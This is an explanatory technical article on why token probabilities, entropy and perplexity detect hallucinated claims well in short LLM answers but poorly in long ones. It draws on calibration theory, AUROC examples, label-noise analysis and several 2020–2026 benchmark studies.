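# Why token-level uncertainty fails to flag false claims in long answers

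## What do token probabilities measure, and why were they expected to reveal errors?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its replies often mix true and false statements, and the false ones usually read just as smoothly. Checking every statement against outside sources takes time and money, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the model itself. Probability is an obvious candidate because the model must already compute a probability for every word that could come next, and a low probability seems to indicate doubt.

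Using token probabilities to flag errors works fairly well for short factual answers and much less well for long ones, and years of refinement have not solved the problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on three small open models from 2023 and reports that the link between uncertainty and false or unsupported output varies from task to task and is often weak.

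### From one token to a whole answer

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At step $t$ it takes the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes the next-token distribution $p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text before the next step.

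Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 1/2 to "Canberra", 1/4 to "Sydney", and 1/8 each to "a" and "located". The surprisal of the token that the model writes is

$$s_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so "Canberra" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "Sydney" 2 bits and "located" 3 bits. Token entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution:

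$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here the entropy is 1.75 bits. It would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 2 bits if the four tokens shared it equally. Surprisal depends on which token the model wrote, while entropy is the same whichever token the model writes at that position. Both are token scores, meaning numbers computed from the distribution at one position.

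For a whole answer of $T$ tokens the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up to the sequence log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1, 1/4 and 1/2 make a sequence with probability 1/16 and log-probability −4 bits. The trouble with this sum is that it grows with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and two hundred tokens at 0.9 each have one below one in a billion, although the model was equally sure at every step. Length normalisation divides the sum by $T$, which gives −1 bit per token in the four-token case. Perplexity turns that average back into a plain number:

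$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The four-token answer has a perplexity of 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens at each step. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give a practical reason for averaging. Harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a summed score would partly measure length.

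Averaging can also hide a single improbable token. Suppose an answer has 199 tokens at probability 0.99 and one token, such as the last digits of a year, at 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.03. An answer whose 200 tokens all have probability 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05, so it looks slightly more doubtful even though none of its tokens has a low probability.

### Claims, hallucinations and confabulations

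A claim is a single statement that a reader can check as true or false, and one sentence may hold several. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) shows a model-written biography of Madonna that gets her number of Grammy Awards wrong in the middle of a paragraph of otherwise ordinary facts. A short answer makes one claim, so a score for the text is also a score for the claim. When an answer makes many claims, a detector has to find the false parts, as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) points out.

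"Hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, has changed in meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still separates hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, from factual errors, which are false about the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, which is the useful sense for a reader who wants to know which claims to distrust.

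*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out confabulations, which are false claims that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between the meanings of several answers. In one example of confabulation, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model that repeats the same popular misconception every time is also wrong, but it is not confabulating, and there is much less reason to expect its probabilities to be spread out.

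### Ranking and calibration

To test a score, researchers label a set of claims as true or false and measure how well the score separates them. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random false claim gets a higher doubt score than a random true one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two false claims have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

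AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including useless ones. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to practice. It is the share of false claims a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag, say, 10% of true claims. Limiting false positives matters because true claims usually outnumber false ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, a detector with 50% recall at a 10% false positive rate raises 140 alarms, 90 of them on true claims.

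Calibration is a different property. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of "30% rain". Likewise, about 80% of the claims with a confidence of 0.8 should be true. A score can pass this test and still barely help to find errors. The table shows three invented scores for the same 100 claims, of which 80 are true. To calculate calibration error here, we group claims with equal confidence and take the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of claims that are true.

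| Confidence that the score assigns | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to every claim | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 to 50 claims (42 true), 0.76 to the other 50 (38 true) | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 to every true claim, 0.98 to every false one | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first two scores are perfectly calibrated but do a poor job of ranking true claims above false ones. The third assigns 98% confidence to false claims, yet a threshold between its two values would flag every error and no true claims. Kadavath and colleagues note that AUROC does not depend on calibration, and they sometimes saw one improve while the other got worse. Evidence that a model is calibrated therefore does not show whether its probabilities can identify the false claims in an answer.

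### What training asks for

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model. This is the average surprisal of real text under the model. It is lowest when $\hat p = p$, that is, when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the text. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If a quarter of the passages that begin "The capital of Australia is" went on with "Sydney", the model with the lowest loss would give "Sydney" a quarter of the probability. Training text does contain errors, and models reproduce them.

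An improbable token can also belong to a true statement. In the Australian example, "a" and "located" together receive a quarter of the probability, but neither is a rival answer to "Canberra". Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a single next-token distribution: which claim to make next (a person's field of study or year of graduation), which wording to use ("art" or "painting"), and which fact to state ("painting" or "sculpture"). Only the third kind bears on whether the claim is true, and neither surprisal nor entropy separates it from the other two.

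Pretraining produces a kind of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for it. The argument uses the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Here $\delta$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in this set minus the share of the training text that does. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta$ near zero. This guarantee is modest, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have $\delta = 0$ without having learned anything from the training text.

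A calibrated model must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that for arbitrary facts, meaning those that no pattern in the data reveals, such a model produces false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

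The result also shows why it was reasonable to expect token scores to reveal errors. If a model has no information about a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, whichever date it writes has a surprisal of about 8.5 bits, and a simple threshold would catch the guess. But Kalai and colleagues assume in their version of this proof that there is only one way to write each fact. The birthday prompt ensures this by requiring a fixed date format, whereas ordinary prose can state the same fact in many ways.

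### The early evidence

The first encouraging results came from machine translation. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to tell users how good a translation was without a reference translation. They assumed that a more confident system translates better, and compared length-normalised log-probability and mean token entropy with professional translators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Across six language pairs, the correlation between log-probability and the ratings ranged from 0.21 (English to German) to 0.65 (Romanian to English). On most pairs, this correlation was close to or better than that of an existing quality predictor that had to be trained on thousands of rated translations. The English to German correlation was low partly because nearly all the translations were good, which left little variation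 to predict.

In the same study, two translations from Estonian had similar average log-probabilities, −0.50 and −0.48, but the translators gave the first a 62 and the second a 1. In the bad translation, very high probabilities on common function words offset low ones on the content words, the same averaging problem as in the 200-token example.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared uncertainty scores in translation and speech recognition. They replaced outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how fast overall quality rose, on a scale where 0 is random order and 100 is perfect order. Ranking outputs by the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over several models, scored 66 to 72 on recordings of read English speech, but only 46 for English to German and 39 for English to French. Ranking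 by entropy did worse everywhere, and the drop was far larger in translation (to 28 and 26) than in speech recognition (to 61 and 69). They argue that translation is more open-ended, so the probabilities of words the system did not write add mostly irrelevant information. Part of the gap between the tasks comes from the automatic quality measure, which compares wording and marks down a good translation that differs from the reference. They did not try to detect single wrong tokens in translations because a valid rewording would have counted as an error.

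They also found that the English-to-German systems tended to copy the input with high confidence when given French sentences instead of English ones. The sequence score therefore usually rated the French input as less uncertain than the English, and its AUROC for detecting the French was 0.19, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that T5, BART and GPT-2, three leading models of the time, were poorly calibrated on question answering. The most influential early result for language models was more encouraging, and it came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on large collections of exam-style questions, labeling the options with letters and reading off the probability of each letter. Calibration improved with size, and the largest models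 were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Further training with human feedback seemed to ruin calibration, but flattening the probabilities by one fixed amount (a "temperature" of 2.5) largely restored it on three different tests. These results encouraged the view that large models carry a usable measure of their own ignorance, and that researchers only had to extract it.

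Multiple-choice questions, however, remove nearly all the differences between predicting text and judging truth. The options are fixed, so the model doesn't choose what to discuss. They are mutually exclusive, so a higher probability for one letter means a lower probability for the others. Each answer is a single letter, so its probability isn't split among paraphrases. After a question and a lettered list, the most likely next token in human-written text is presumably the letter of the correct answer, so predicting that token is almost the same task as judging which answer is true.

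Kadavath and colleagues would not have expected calibrated responses without visible answer options, because the probability of one answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Even with visible options, calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. It was also poorer when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which forces the model to judge each answer separately instead of comparing them.

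An appendix to the paper also tested token scores on free text. Average surprisal partly separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions. A second test estimated the entropy across 200 sampled answers to each question, on the hypothesis that a model that didn't know the answer would make many different guesses. This worked for trivia, but on programming problems, where a solution runs to many tokens, the AUROC fell as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. The paper concluded that this entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially as models become more capable.

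## How much worse do token scores do on long answers?

The early tests on translation and trivia gave each output one score. An answer that makes dozens of claims needs a label and a score for each claim. Obeso and colleagues did this for short and long answers with the same models and scoring methods, so this section starts with their results.

### The same scores in two settings

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, open models that Meta released in 2024 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The short answers were replies to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with known answers. The long answers were replies to prompts from LongFact and HealthBench. LongFact contains requests for detailed information on a topic, and the researchers added an instruction to include as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible. HealthBench contains medical questions from lay people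 and health professionals.

All three tests used the entity as their unit, roughly a name, date, quantity or citation. For the long answers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence on each, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as false. An entity also had to be correct in its sentence, so a real university in the wrong person's biography should count as an error. For the trivia questions, the only entity that mattered was the answer itself, which a model compared with the known answer.

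Entities usually have several tokens (the median in one of the long test sets was five), so the researchers needed a rule for combining token scores. They gave each entity $e$ the highest score of any token in it:

$$S(e) = \max_{t \in e} s_t.$$

In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and averaging over the phrase would dilute their scores, just as perplexity can hide one improbable date in a 200-token answer. Besides token entropy, the paper tested a "token-level perplexity". The table calls it surprisal because it is the exponential of surprisal and so ranks entities in the same order. The recall figures are for a 10% false positive rate.

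| Test set | Score | AUROC, 8B | Recall, 8B | AUROC, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short) | Surprisal | 0.90 | 75% | 0.81 | 50% |
| TriviaQA (short) | Token entropy | 0.94 | 86% | 0.84 | 55% |
| LongFact (long) | Surprisal | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| LongFact (long) | Token entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| HealthBench (long) | Surprisal | 0.65 | 20% | 0.64 | 24% |
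| HealthBench (long) | Token entropy | 0.67 | 25% | 0.65 | 24% |

For the smaller model, the AUROC of token entropy falls by 0.20 on LongFact and by 0.27 on HealthBench. Recall drops further, from 86% to between 25% and 29%. The larger model loses less, mainly because its scores were already worse on the short questions. Another set of long prompts, on biographies, citations, court cases and specialised topics, gave AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.75 for both models and both scores, so the LongFact result doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

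Obeso and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. This method did worse on long answers too, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. It doesn't use the token scores of the original answer, so either false statements in long answers are harder to detect by other means too, or the labels for long answers are less reliable.

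### What 30% recall means for a reader

Suppose a long answer contains 120 entities, 18 of them false. Token entropy achieves about 30% recall at a 10% false positive rate on LongFact. At those rates, it would flag 5 of the false entities and 10 of the 102 true ones, so two out of three flags would be wrong. The unflagged text would be only slightly more reliable than the whole answer, with false entities making up 12% (13 of roughly 105) instead of 15%.

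If token entropy had the same 86% recall here as on trivia, the same reader would see 15 or 16 correct flags and the same 10 wrong ones. Only two or three errors would remain among the roughly 94 unflagged entities, which is less than 3%, so the flags could be useful to the reader.

As the model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong. If only 6 of the 120 entities are false, the 30% detector produces about 2 correct flags and 11 wrong ones, although its AUROC and recall have not changed. An answer with no errors would still get about 12 flags. The main practical difference between the two settings is that a 10% false positive rate puts an unnecessary warning on one in ten correct answers to single questions, but several on practically every long answer.

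### Flags on most of the text

This example has the same proportions as the average biography in HalluEntity, a dataset that Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built for *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* to test token scores on individual words and phrases. They used 157 ChatGPT biographies that an earlier project, FActScore, had split into short factual statements and checked against Wikipedia. They then had GPT-4o match each true or false verdict to the corresponding words in the biography, and reviewed the results. For instance, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true statement about the date and a false one about the place, so "March 9, 1941" is labeled true and "Ramos Mejia" false. The dataset has 18,785 labeled words and phrases, of which 15% are false.

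The researchers averaged the token scores in each unit, using probabilities from 17 open models. With Llama-3-8B, surprisal and token entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57, not much better than guessing. Across all 17 models, surprisal ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 and entropy from 0.54 to 0.66. Phi-2, one of the smallest models tested, had the highest AUROC on both measures, and larger models usually did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

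At an AUROC of 0.57, most flags were wrong. Yeh and colleagues chose the threshold with the best balance of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall. With Llama-3-8B, the best threshold for surprisal found 74% of the false units at a precision of 18%, compared with 15% for flagging every word. In the average biography, that means 13 correct flags and about 60 wrong ones. The best threshold for entropy gives 15 correct flags and about 75 wrong ones, which together mark three quarters of the text.

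Many of the wrong flags are on correct names. Yeh and colleagues found that informative words often get high uncertainty scores whether or not they are correct. One score that builds on surprisal and entropy highlighted "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" in a biography where both were accurate. Names in this dataset are false more often than other words, so a score that only picks out names will do better than chance without helping a reader tell false names from true ones.

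Some refinements helped much more than others. Claim-conditioned probability, which is designed to discount alternative wordings, also had an AUROC of 0.57. Weighting each token by its importance to the meaning of the sentence raised the AUROC to 0.67. The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. Among other steps, it gives a score of zero to every word outside a list of keyword types. At its best threshold, Focus found 66% of the false units at 38% precision, or about 12 correct flags and 19 wrong ones per biography.

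### Ranking across answers and within one answer

AUROC for long answers can be calculated in two ways. The pooled version compares every false claim with every true claim across all answers, while the within-answer version only compares claims from the same answer. Someone reading a single answer needs a good within-answer score, which a good pooled score does not guarantee.

A doubt score can have a high pooled AUROC because it separates easy topics from hard ones, even if it can't locate the errors within an answer. For example, an answer on an easy topic might have nine true claims and one false one, all scored 0.2, while an answer on a hard topic has one true claim and nine false ones, all scored 0.8. Pooling the two answers gives 100 pairs of a true and a false claim. The false claim has the higher score in 81 pairs, the same score in 18, and the lower score in one, so the pooled AUROC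 is 0.90. The within-answer AUROC is only 0.5, because all the claims in each answer have the same score.

The figures for LongFact, HealthBench and HalluEntity all come from ranking entities across the whole test set. Some of the separation may therefore come from differences between topics, since an answer about an obscure scientist probably has more errors and more uncertain tokens than one about a president.

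Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured both versions. They wanted labels without any errors, so they wrote programs that generate tasks with exactly one correct output. Their benchmark, SALT, has six main tasks:

- multiplying two matrices;
- computing a Kronecker product, in which each number of one matrix multiplies the whole of another;
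- working out what a Python function returns for a given input;
- deducing the truth values of variables from logical formulas;
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement;
- listing, in order, every word of some category (such as colours) in a passage.

Comparing strings then shows which items are correct, so no human or model has to judge them. The smallest unit is a single item, such as one number in a matrix, and the next is a line, such as a row. The six tasks contain 54,797 items in 1,748 answers, and the researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

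For many of these models, the within-answer AUROC for single items lay between 0.45 and 0.7. Plots of the scores for matrix multiplication and DNA show that the distributions for correct and incorrect items overlap almost everywhere, which explains the low AUROC. With all answers pooled, ranking was clearly better for whole lines than for single items, and the difference was too consistent across models to be chance. The difference was small for DNA and much larger for the word lists.

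Amit and colleagues do not claim to fully explain why scores work better for lines. One plausible reason is that a line is wrong if any item in it is wrong, so a line score can combine evidence from many tokens without identifying which of them is wrong. A reader who sees a flagged line still has to check everything in it.

Token-based scores still did better in this study than asking the models to state their confidence. The best score for ranking was the plain sum of log-probabilities over the unit. Longer numbers get lower sums and are also harder to compute, so some of this score's success may reflect the item's size rather than the model's uncertainty. Step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but worsened the ranking.

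Each task in SALT has one correct output, so a model cannot paraphrase it or choose a different fact to mention, as it could in prose. Token scores still rank single items poorly without these two sources of harmless uncertainty. Some of the failure on long answers must therefore have another cause, unless the labels themselves produce the poor ranking.

SALT's grading rule may account for part of the drop in performance on long answers. It compares the first item of the output with the first correct item, the second with the second, and so on. If a passage mentions red, blue, green and black, and the model leaves out blue, then "green" and "black" count as errors because they are in the wrong positions, even though the model copied both correctly and had no reason to be uncertain about them. Amit and colleagues tried an alignment procedure that allows for such gaps, and measured accuracy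 rose, most of all on the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results, arguing that a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is a real mistake. That is reasonable for matrices, but the rule lowers the AUROC of any score that reflects uncertainty about an item's content rather than its position.

The tasks also differ from factual prose because they test calculation, deduction and copying, and involve no claims about people or events. Errors are far more common than in biographies, and on average the models got only 38% of the DNA items right. Some answers are short, with the matrix multiplication set averaging about three numbers per answer.

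### How much could wrong labels explain?

SALT avoids human and model judges because wrong labels distort AUROC. The simplest case is when the errors in the labels have nothing to do with the scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what happens then. Let $A$ be the real AUROC, $a$ the share of items with a "true" label that really are true, and $b$ the share with a "false" label that really are false. Their formula simplifies to

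$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

Random label errors therefore shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the detectors stay in the same order. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the factor is 0.8, and a perfect detector appears to have an AUROC of 0.90.

Label errors might account for the drop between trivia and LongFact. For the smaller Llama model, the performance of token entropy fell from 0.94 to 0.74. Label errors alone would produce that drop if about 22% of the labels in each group were wrong, and the actual error rate is close to that. Obeso and colleagues had a person independently label 50 of the entities, and the person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. They also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling procedure found 81% of these errors and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged entities.

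A different result from the same study shows that the labels cannot be quite so bad. Detectors that the researchers trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.894 on LongFact with the same model and the same labels. No detector can have a real AUROC above 1, so by the formula the shrinking factor must be at least 0.394/0.5, or about 0.79. In the other three combinations of model and test set, the trained detectors reached 0.896 to 0.906, which puts the smallest possible factor between 0.79 and 0.81. Dividing each token score's distance from 0.5 by the factor for its own combination gives an upper limit:

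| | Token entropy, measured | Highest value that random label errors allow |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.65 | 0.68 |

All four limits remain below the trivia results of 0.94 and 0.84. However, the trained detectors learned from labels that the same procedure had produced, so they may have picked up its tendencies, including its mistakes. This would inflate their AUROC and weaken the argument. When a different Claude model relabelled 224 of the answers, the detectors scored slightly higher, which is partial evidence against a large effect.

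Label errors can also make a token score look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues show that if the mistakes in the labels depend on something that also affects the score, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and the ranking of methods can change. They mention rare words as a possible example. In the LongFact labels, a true but obscure fact is likely to be labelled "Insufficient Information", which counts as false, and a model is also likely to give its tokens low probability. The low probability then counts as detecting an error, although the fact is true. The real AUROC of the token scores could therefore be lower than the measured one, and nobody has measured how much these two effects offset each other.

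### Length bias in the labels for short answers

The best-documented bias of this kind concerns length, and it mostly affects the short-answer results that researchers compare long answers against. Many studies judge whether an answer is correct by its word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Its usual form, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that are in this sequence and the fraction of the reference's words that are.

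Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The reply "Canberra" gets an F1 score of 1. The reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6, because only one of its six words is in the reference, and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.29. Some studies use a threshold of 0.3, which would count this correct sentence as a hallucination. Its summed surprisal is also likely to be higher than that of the one-word reply. Surprisal then seems to have detected an error, when both scores only reflect the length of the answer.

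Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores against seven ways of labelling answers, with four models and four question sets. Which score came out best depended on the labelling method. Answer length in tokens or characters, used on its own as a detector, was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged correctness. The language model's judgments also agreed best with those of human raters, who assessed 450 of the answers.

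*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be. On questions from real Google searches, the perplexity of answers by Mistral-7B, another small open model, had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels but only 0.58 with labels from a language model judge. For Llama-3.1-8B the change was smaller, and on trivia questions the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.79. With the judge's labels, Mistral's perplexity reached only 0.50 to 0.63 on three sets of short questions, so token scores do not work well on all short answers either.

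None of the long-answer studies above used word overlap for its labels, so their figures do not have this fault. Older short-answer results may be inflated, however, so comparing the long-answer figures with them may overstate how much worse token scores do on long answers.

### Differences other than length

The trivia results of Obeso and colleagues also overstate how well token scores work, for another reason. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question five times, kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, and then balanced the two groups. Balancing does not affect AUROC, which does not depend on how many items are true. The filter does affect it, because it removes every question on which the model wavered between a right and a wrong answer, and a token score is most likely to get those questions wrong. They applied no such filter to the entities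 in long answers and could not easily have done so, because a second answer to the same prompt may not mention the same entities.

*The Illusion of Progress* used TriviaQA without the filter and reported 0.79 for the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B, while Obeso and colleagues reported 0.90 for surprisal. Perplexity averages over the whole answer, whereas Obeso and colleagues used the highest token surprisal in the answer entity. *The Illusion of Progress* also counts refusals as hallucinations. The filter probably explains a large part of the difference, but nobody has isolated its effect.

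The prompts also differ. A trivia question asks for one fact that somebody thought worth asking about, while the LongFact prompts ask for as many details as possible, which pushes the model to keep going after it has run out of facts it has learned well. Scoring each entity by its highest token score also makes long entities more likely to get a high score, whether or not they are true. Some of the extracted entities are long clauses unlike any trivia answer, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson".

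HalluEntity has different problems. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities came from other models. If ChatGPT correctly names an obscure film that wasn't in Llama-3-8B's training data, Llama's surprisal will be high even if ChatGPT's was low. The figure of 0.57 therefore describes how well one model's surprisal predicts another model's mistakes. The dataset also counts function words and even commas as true "entities". A model can easily be uncertain whether "and" or a full stop comes next, which produces false positives that don't matter to a reader checking only names and dates. Including function words also helps Focus, which sets their scores to zero before the comparison. The results on LongFact and HealthBench are much better evidence than the 0.57 of whether a model's own token scores can identify its own false names.

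### The size of the gap

In *OpenHalDet*, a newer benchmark, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the same prompts, labels and sampling settings for each. They gave each response a single label because they found it hard to define smaller units that suit questions, summaries and computer code alike. A summary with one wrong detail gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout, so the benchmark cannot show whether a score finds the false claim in a long text. It does show how perplexity performs on different types of text.

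Three of the studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so it is possible to put their results for surprisal and perplexity side by side.

| Text | What carries the label | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, after filtering | Answer entity | 0.90 | Obeso and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | Whole answer | 0.79 | *The Illusion of Progress* |
| Google search questions | Whole answer | 0.70 | *The Illusion of Progress* |
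| SQuAD questions, without the source passage | Whole answer | 0.69 | *The Illusion of Progress* |
| Question-answering sets, average | Whole answer | 0.76 | Li and colleagues |
| Text based on retrieved documents | Whole answer | 0.71 | Li and colleagues |
| Summaries | Whole answer | 0.64 | Li and colleagues |
| LongFact | Each entity | 0.76 | Obeso and colleagues |
| HealthBench | Each entity | 0.65 | Obeso and colleagues |

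Surprisal scores 0.14 lower on LongFact and 0.25 lower on HealthBench than on the filtered trivia questions. Compared with the unfiltered questions, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.14, and the LongFact result is better than the results for two of the short question sets. These comparisons are loose because the studies differ in scoring and labels, but they still make it hard to argue that length alone makes token scores go from excellent to poor.

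The pattern also varies by model. Li and colleagues found that perplexity did worse on summaries than on questions for all four of their main models. On text based on retrieved documents, it did worse than on questions for the two Llama models but better for Alibaba's two Qwen models (0.69 against 0.67 for the smaller and 0.74 against 0.67 for the larger).

The evidence that token scores perform poorly on long answers is stronger than the evidence for the size of the drop. Surprisal and token entropy, computed from a model's own probabilities, scored between 0.64 and 0.76 across three sets of long prompts and two models. A generous allowance for random label errors raises the highest score to about 0.83. These figures are pooled across answers, and the SALT results suggest that ranking within a single answer may be even worse, though none of these studies measured that for factual prose.

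A score with an AUROC of around 0.75 can still be useful for single questions. A system that declines the questions it is most unsure about will be wrong less often on the rest, even if it also declines some it would have got right. In a long answer, a score with the same AUROC is applied to a hundred or more entities, most of them correct, and it flags more correct entities than false ones.

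## Why does having many ways to say the same thing hide the signal?

Token scores mostly flag correct text in long answers. One reason is that a model can give nearly all its probability to one fact but divide it among many ways of stating that fact. Each wording then has a low probability, just as it would if the model had divided its probability among rival facts.

### Entropy of the text and entropy of the meaning

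Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat a meaning as the set of all texts that express it. The probability of a meaning $c$ is then the sum over its wordings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

This makes it possible to split the entropy of an answer in two. Let $S$ be the text of the answer and $C$ its meaning, both for a fixed prompt. The chain rule for entropy expands the joint entropy of the pair in either order:

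$$H(S) + H(C \mid S) = H(C) + H(S \mid C).$$

If the text fixes its meaning, someone who has read it has nothing left to learn about the meaning. Then $H(C \mid S) = 0$, and

$$\underbrace{H(S)}_{\text{text}} = \underbrace{H(C)}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{H(S \mid C)}_{\text{wording given meaning}}.$$

The last term is the entropy among the wordings of each meaning, averaged over the meanings in proportion to their probability.

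Suppose two models answer "What is the capital of France?" The first always names Paris, but phrases the answer in four equally likely ways. The second names one of two cities and has one phrasing for each.

| Possible answers | Text entropy | Meaning entropy | Wording entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "France's capital is Paris" (1/4 each) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
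| "Paris", "Lyon" (1/2 each) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the second model is unsure of the capital, but text entropy ranks the first as more doubtful.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example of two sets of answers with the same text entropy but different meaning entropy. In the first, a model assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", so text entropy and meaning entropy are both 1.36 bits. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", text entropy is still 1.36 bits, but meaning entropy drops to 0.47 bits. The other 0.89 bits come only from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

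The identity fails for ambiguous text. A model might give equal probability to someone being born in the American state of Georgia and in the country of Georgia, and write "Georgia" every time. The text entropy is then zero bits, while the meaning entropy is one bit. In factual prose, the surrounding sentences usually resolve such ambiguity, and then text entropy cannot be lower than meaning entropy. Low text entropy therefore shows that the model puts most of its probability on one version of the facts, although that version may be false. High text entropy could come from uncertainty about the facts or from variation in phrasing. A user who raises the alarm threshold to avoid flagging harmless variation in phrasing will also stop flagging one or two bits of uncertainty about the facts.

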